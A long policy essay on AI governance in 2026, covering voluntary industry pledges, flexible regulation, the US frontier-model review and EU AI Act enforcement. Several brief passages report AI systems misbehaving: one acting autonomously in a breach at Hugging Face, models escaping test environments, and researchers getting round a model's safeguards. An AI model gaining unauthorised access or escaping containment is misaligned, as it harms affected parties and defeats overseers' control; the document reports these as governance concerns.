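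King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company that joins benefits from the programme's reputation whether or not it cleans up, and if outsiders cannot tell which members have cleaned up, those that have not gain most. The study cannot fully establish that membership slowed improvement, because companies chose whether to join and those that did may have differed in ways the data missed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

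In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. This may be because accidents damage a company's own equipment and injure its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, AI companies are most likely to keep the promises that also protect themselves. They have a commercial reason to guard their model weights against theft, but much less reason to delay a profitable release because of a risk to strangers.

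The comparison is imperfect because AI companies' promises are harder to check. King and Lenox could detect the programme's weakness because the law required plants to report their emissions. Wang and colleagues had no equivalent mandatory data and relied on what AI companies chose to publish.

### The promises of late 2026

The American chemical association eventually required outside certification of its members. Six AI companies took a step toward similar outside checks on 29 September 2026, when they signed a new accord with the White House. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), give oversight staff enough authority, accept independent audits and have an independent board committee review progress.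 President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

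These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because each company has until New Year's Day to hire an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are closer to an ethical guideline. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders at a Scottish country house in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, sets out all ten principles in full. They state, for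 instance, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that humans must remain accountable where stakes are ultimate, and that AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.

It is unclear who, if anyone, has signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names most of the same companies, but only as having sent participants who contributed to the work. According to Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), the document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The Ditchley Foundation says that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and its announcement mentions no monitoring. A company that launched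 a model without any safety testing would plainly lack prudence, but in less extreme cases critics would find it hard to show that anyone had broken a promise.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise may still fall under general laws against misleading people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a law about AI to act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

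The FTC used this power against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The company had told users it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, and would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. According to the FTC, it broke both promises and used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. That remedy could deter an AI company far more than a small fine, since the model may be its most valuable asset.

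Promises about frontier models would be harder to enforce. Everalbum's promises concerned its customers' own photos, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to test for help with biological weapons, so the FTC might struggle to show that breaking such a promise affected their choice. A developer can also publish a weaker framework before it acts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, which makes it hard to argue that it misled the public about its current policy. Political will is also uncertain. Duball observes that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Yet Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the White House task force on AI, which agreed the December deadlines with the companies.

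Securities law protects investors, who may care more than customers do about a company's safety record. A company that sells shares can be liable for a false statement about something important to investors, but courts distinguish between facts and aspirations. After the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code, shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not state as fact that everyone obeyed it. By contrast, in 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised Delphia, an investment adviser, for claiming that it used AI to analyse its clients' data when it did not. An AI company is therefore probably more likely to be liable for falsely saying that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities than for saying that it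 is committed to safety.

Companies can limit this risk by warning investors. Duball reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering described possible harm from autonomous AI and "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to say later that they did not know.

Contract law gives the public less power to enforce these promises. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the space agency NASA, passengers sued over a privacy promise on the airline's website. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the case, holding that a general statement of policy was not a contract and noting that the passengers did not claim to have read it. A business or government that buys access to a model has more power, because it can require the developer to follow the safety framework as a term of the purchase agreement and sue if the developer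 does not.

People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue without relying on a company's safety promises. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI system acted autonomously. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers. Their claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised about safety, but they can bring it only after the harm has happened. A legislature can act earlier by making safety promises legally binding, as California did when it required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

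## Flexible regulation and the argument for it

California lets developers write their own frameworks, so it can require safety work without specifying what that work must be. Governments have several other ways to do this, most with less legal force.

### Forms of flexible regulation

Flexible regulation requires the least change when existing regulators apply a set of broad principles in their own fields. A medicines regulator judges diagnostic software and a financial regulator judges lending models, each under laws it already enforces.

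A rule on outcomes states the result a firm must achieve, and it works best when someone can measure that result before much damage is done. In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building requirements with performance goals, such as walls that keep water out. Builders turned to cheaper designs and claddings with no long record of use, and many of the houses leaked and rotted. The consultancy PwC estimated in 2009 that the failures affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion to fix. A rule that a vulnerability-finding model must not help attackers would have a similar weakness, because the clearest sign that a firm had broken it would be a successful attack.

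When outcomes are hard to measure, a government can require each firm to plan for its own risks. The firm identifies what could go wrong, writes down its controls, keeps records and shows them to an inspector. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe how food producers do this by finding the points in their production lines where contamination can enter. Firms may write plans they don't follow, but plans can have some effect. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that toxic releases fell further at American plants in states that required pollution-prevention planning, although the difference faded after about six years.

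In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries its product on a limited number of real customers under official supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. In a voluntary government review, a developer lets officials test a model before release, but they have no formal power to stop the release.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of flexible regulation usually argue that AI changes faster than statutes can, that companies know more about their systems than officials do, and that detailed rules written early lock in early mistakes. They conclude that rules officials can revise should work better.

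Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law's failure to keep up with technology. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. But a law can govern a technology it doesn't mention. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump directed prosecutors to use a computer-crime statute from the 1980s against people who hack with AI.

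Political disagreement also accounts for much of the delay. An American AI civil rights bill introduced in 2024 had not reached a floor vote two years later (Liu, 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*). Infighting held up even the voluntary executive order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The need for speed is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to do without statutes.

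A developer usually knows its model better than any official does. That knowledge gives the developer influence over the rules and creates a risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. A company that helps define "dangerous" can choose a definition that excludes its own products. Developers also do not know everything about their models. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the US government acted on their report.

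Rules that identify risky models by the computation used to train them, such as California's, illustrate the worry about early mistakes. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models. David Collingridge described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Advocates of flexibility tend to cite the lack of early knowledge, but the difficulty of making changes later is a reason not to wait.

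Open-ended rules also leave companies unable to tell what the law requires of them. Large companies can pay lawyers to guess, while small ones may give up or take the risk. Regulated companies sometimes ask for firmer rules themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called for rules on frontier models "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all developers.

The conclusion that revisable rules do better assumes that officials will tighten them as well as loosen them. Officials may only loosen them, because the companies affected by a rule lobby all year, whereas the public tends to pay attention after an accident. Rules that are easy to change are also easy to abolish. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. But seventeen months later, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well AI could find and exploit software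 flaws, the same administration set up its own review of frontier models. This suggests that flexible rules tighten mainly after a scare, unless someone has a duty to collect evidence and reconsider them on a schedule.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It left existing regulators to interpret the principles for their own sectors, and did not create an AI regulator or pass an AI statute. The government expected that it would later require regulators by law to take the principles into account, but it never did.

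In February 2024 the UK government asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April and offered them £10 million to build expertise. A House of Commons committee called that sum clearly insufficient, given the revenues of the companies the regulators would oversee.

The approach can work where an existing law already covers the risk. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, saying that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks its My AI chatbot posed to users, including children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator did not need an AI law because data protection law already required the assessment and allowed the regulator to order Snap to stop using people's data.

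The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the UK economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator or only partial oversight. General-purpose models are also hard for sectoral regulators to oversee, because each regulator sees only the uses in its own field. A model that finds software vulnerabilities, for example, can serve banks, hospitals and criminals. Britain's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it depends on developers for access and cannot block a release.

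### Japan's Act without penalties

Japan passed a statute devoted to AI in 2025 but attached no penalties to it. The Act creates a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, requires a national AI plan and calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and advise the companies involved. Most of the detail is in non-binding guidelines from individual ministries.

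Some of these guidelines bind in practice. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data. When farmers or cooperatives use government subsidies to buy smart farming equipment, their service contracts must follow the guidelines. Suppliers can ignore the guidelines, but they then lose the subsidised customers.

Governments can also put pressure on companies through official requests. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal advice, which a company may follow because it will need the ministry's goodwill later. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to stop its Sora 2 video generator from copying anime and manga characters, and the digital minister mentioned the new Act as a possible next step. About a week earlier, OpenAI had already said it would give rights holders more control over their characters. American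 studios were also complaining, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Japanese request made. A foreign developer that needs little from Japanese ministries also has less reason to comply than a domestic one.

### The American review of frontier models

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified benchmark. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order states that nothing in the section on this review authorises mandatory licensing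 or preclearance.

The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray said that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

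The leading developers were already cooperating to some degree. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test their major models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access. Meta had not joined by late June, when the White House publicly urged it to do so, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

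The best-documented results come from June 2026, before the new review process existed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

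Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Such approval is close to the preclearance that the order disclaims.

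In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI called its agreement voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and that the officials gave feedback. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The wider release followed in July.

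Government pressure clearly changed both companies' conduct, but that pressure did not come from the order. In Anthropic's case it came from export law, and OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after seeing that law take a rival's best models offline. Roytburg and Nolan cite Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics add that a company refused permission would have no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

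The administration finished its voluntary framework in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to the framework. People briefed on the meeting told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review, the company must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

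The last of these conditions covers companies' internal use of powerful models before release, a risk that many proposals miss. But the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese releases that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether a review since August has delayed or changed a model.

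Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. Smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Under the order, officials were to design the framework with AI developers, and the final review window was a third as long as the draft's. This is good evidence of industry influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the large companies also bear the delay and the restrictions on staff, while developers of open models escape both. If the text were public, critics could check which explanation fits better.

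### A joint statement and a count of provisions

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) set out much of the same philosophy. Ministers supported them at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September. The principles cover emerging technologies in general, from research funding to adoption, and do not mention AI by name.

The ministers aim to apply existing sectoral rules first and to write new ones only where there are gaps. They favour standards that specify performance and let firms choose the technical approach. They also support sandboxes and temporary exemptions from some rules, and want regulators to use the results when they revise regulations. Each item is phrased as an aim ("We aim to"), and the text does not provide for monitoring or penalties.

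The ministers ask governments to update requirements that are "no longer appropriately calibrated" to the technology, which could mean either tightening or loosening them. They single out the opportunity cost of delayed adoption as something to weigh, but don't give comparable prominence to the danger of acting too late against a harm. They do ask for risk management in sandboxes and for a balance of risks and opportunities, but a government that wanted only to deregulate could still follow nearly all of the text.

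In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) study how far countries already rely on non-binding rules. They examined economies with no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one jurisdiction, and read the original texts provision by provision. They looked for four things that together make a chain of accountability: assessment of serious risks, testing, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents.

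Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on their findings. Bans were nearly four times as likely to concern how someone uses a system as what the system is capable of, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses it.

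The 22 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because the other 78 per cent does not measure soft law in operation. It includes national strategies and draft laws as well as guidance that companies already follow. Counting also gives a single recommendation the same weight as a duty backed by large fines. The absence of binding duties on developers is the stronger finding because it does not depend on how the researchers counted.

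Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Many countries have in effect adopted Britain's approach, whether or not they chose it. Their existing bodies mostly supervise companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, and have little power over the company that trained the model. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism the paper discusses, thinks these countries should accept this and concentrate on how people use AI, because they cannot constrain American or Chinese developers.

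### What sandboxes have shown

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox, for financial technology, in 2016. A firm applies, agrees a test plan with the regulator and offers its product to a small number of customers under a restricted licence. The regulator reviewed the first year in its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared the finances of firms that entered the sandbox with those of similar firms that had not.

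Utah opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020 and required participants to report complaints, which gave officials a rough indicator of harm to clients. Britain's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies test medical AI products to find out where existing device rules fit badly.

| Evidence | Outcomes measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority's review | Progress to market and investment | About 90% of first-round firms that finished testing moved towards a wider launch; at least 40% attracted investment |
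| Cornelli and colleagues | Capital raised | 15% more capital after entry; a 50% higher chance of raising any |
| Utah legal services | Complaints of harm | Few complaints relative to the number of services |
| AI Airlock | Problems with existing rules | Lessons on issues such as invented answers and monitoring after sale |

The financial regulator chose which firms to admit and may have picked ones that investors would have backed anyway. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing early entrants with firms that entered later. Their results suggest that investors know less than they would like about a young firm and take its admission as a good sign.

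That is useful for the firm, but it is little evidence of how customers fare. A sandbox could raise investment in firms by 15 per cent and still let them launch products that harm people. Utah's figures come closer to measuring safety, but clients do not always know when they have received bad legal advice, and there was no comparison with ordinary law firms. None of this evidence shows that a sandbox made an AI system safer than normal regulation would have.

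The approach used in finance also transfers poorly to frontier models. A trial of a payment app can be limited to a few hundred customers, the firm can compensate any who lose money, and the regulator can close the trial. A small trial of a vulnerability-finding model would reveal ordinary faults, but it would probably not show what a determined attacker could do with the model once millions of people had access. If the weights leaked during the trial, closing it would not stop people from using the model.

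### When voluntary rules become binding

Liu compares two American texts that began as voluntary, only one of which moved towards binding law. NIST published that text, the Cybersecurity Framework, in 2014, after an executive order the year before. It gave organisations a shared vocabulary for managing digital risks but imposed no duties on them. Later in 2014, Congress gave NIST a continuing role in the framework and kept it voluntary.

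Federal agencies already had security officers and annual audits under an older statute. In 2016 officials reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions, so agencies began following the framework before it was compulsory. A 2017 executive order required agencies to use it and held agency heads responsible for cyber risk. Agencies had 90 days to report to the White House budget office, which could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly.

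The framework then spread through government contracts, and many private companies adopted it as their default. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, let companies defend themselves against customers' data breach lawsuits by showing that their security programme follows a recognised standard such as the framework. The framework remains voluntary, however, for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

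The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights never moved from voluntary principles to law. The Obama administration published its seven principles on personal data in 2012 and said it wanted Congress to enact them. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry groups called the bill a burden on innovation, while consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress formally introduced it.

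Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The executive branch controls its agencies' budgets and chooses its contractors, so it could make the cybersecurity framework binding without a new statute. It had no such control over the companies that collect consumers' data, so the privacy principles needed a vote in Congress. Two cases are not enough to establish this explanation, especially as privacy was also the more divisive subject. But Japan's farm-data guidelines fit it, since they bind those who want a subsidy.

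For AI, Liu expects government purchasing to provide the leverage, because a federal contract brings a developer revenue and prestige. This would work best on the companies that most want government business. It may have little effect on a developer whose customers are mostly private, and none on one that publishes its model weights abroad.

Courts offer another route that does not depend on government purchasing. Ropes & Gray observes that when most of an industry follows a voluntary framework, it tends to become the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. A developer that skipped the American review might then find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. But courts, insurers and state legislatures can use a standard only if they can read it, and the White House kept this one private.

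## Binding AI laws that leave the method open

The EU, California, New York and South Korea have passed AI laws that impose duties but leave the method of meeting them to more detailed documents. In the EU, this is mainly a code that independent experts drafted. In California and New York, each developer writes its own plan, and in South Korea, the government issues a decree and guidelines.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

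The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many distinct tasks. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission had no power to enforce the rules until August 2026.

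Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must document how it built the model and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It must also inform companies that build products on the model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the developer must have a copyright policy for training data and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of that data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

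Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the line. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
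- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. The developer of a vulnerability-finding model would have to study what attackers could do with it and take steps to stop them. The Act leaves open whether that calls for an outside tester and what result the tester should accept.

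### The Code of Practice

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts finished it in July 2025, after about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in drafting it. One chapter provides a standard form for the documentation and another covers copyright. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

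Under that chapter, a developer first writes a safety framework. The developer must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. It then tests the model, compares the results with those levels and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must send the AI Office a report explaining that judgement by the time it releases the model. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

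The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code is less specific about acceptable risk, which it lets the developer decide, subject to the AI Office's view of whether the reasoning is sound.

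The Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code still have the same duties. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission has suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may face more questions than signatories do.

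One advantage of signing the Code is that the Commission can take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine, but signing does not give the company immunity. Only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of compliance. Europe's standards bodies are running late, so the Code has become the main text that companies and officials base their arguments on.

### From an information request to a fine

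The Commission can use more intrusive powers as its concerns become more serious. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if the company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and failing to answer that request can itself lead to a fine.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access to the model, including its source code.

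Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern, to reduce a particular risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Officials may first negotiate with the company and make any commitments it offers legally binding. The Act calls these corrective measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

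The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The provision, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a company for breaking any one of its duties, without first testing the model or ordering a correction. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing to give access. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

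### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September, and some accounts, including Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, give that as the date they were sent. The Commission said then that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports. It has not named them, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

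Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions the EU sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, because officials had already been in close contact with others. Those questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

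The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, and an outsider can check compliance by looking for the document. Euractiv had found that many developers published only sketchy information or none. After the cooperative first year, non-compliance with one of the Act's easiest duties still seems to have been common.

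The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies over models that escaped from test environments, and that the investigations could begin in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research activities, so the companies may dispute whether it covers escapes during testing.

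Thomas Regnier, another Commission spokesman, had sounded firmer in September, saying that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first claim was overstated, since older models still had almost a year to comply and many of the Act's other rules did not yet apply.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers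 at AI companies. A team of 36 can read several dozen replies, but testing models from half a dozen developers that each release new ones every few months would be much harder.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The AI Act also regulates what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and a year later for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

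In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal made the length of the delay depend on when technical standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026, and Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) records the Council's formal adoption. The final law instead sets fixed dates, delaying the first group by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 and the second by twelve months to 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

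The case for delay was mainly practical. The European Commission pointed to implementation problems raised in consultations during 2025. Companies would have had to meet broad requirements before the standards explaining them were finished. Small companies would have found this hardest, and companies of every size risked building compliance systems they would soon have to replace. Many governments were not ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some European companies also feared that the strictest rules would slow them down against American and Chinese competitors.

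Opponents of delay began to organise before the Commission made its proposal. Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reports that 31 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, wrote to Virkkunen in September 2025 asking for the rules to apply on time. The delay, which followed missed deadlines by governments and standards bodies, leaves people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime without the protection the law was meant to give them. The effects can also last beyond the new dates, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their makers change them significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

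The practical argument is convincing for requirements that depend on a technical method, such as how accurate a system must be and how to measure it. It is weaker for duties a company could meet without waiting for a standard, such as keeping logs or giving a named person the power to overrule the software. Legislators could have delayed only the technical requirements and kept the other duties on schedule.

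The same package also tightened the law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also strengthened the AI Office's powers, particularly over general-purpose models and systems embedded in very large online platforms, as The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported in May.

### California, New York and South Korea

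California passed its law after a stricter bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it. It has applied since 1 January 2026.

SB 53's strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The framework must include the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally.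 The law does not set these capability thresholds. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

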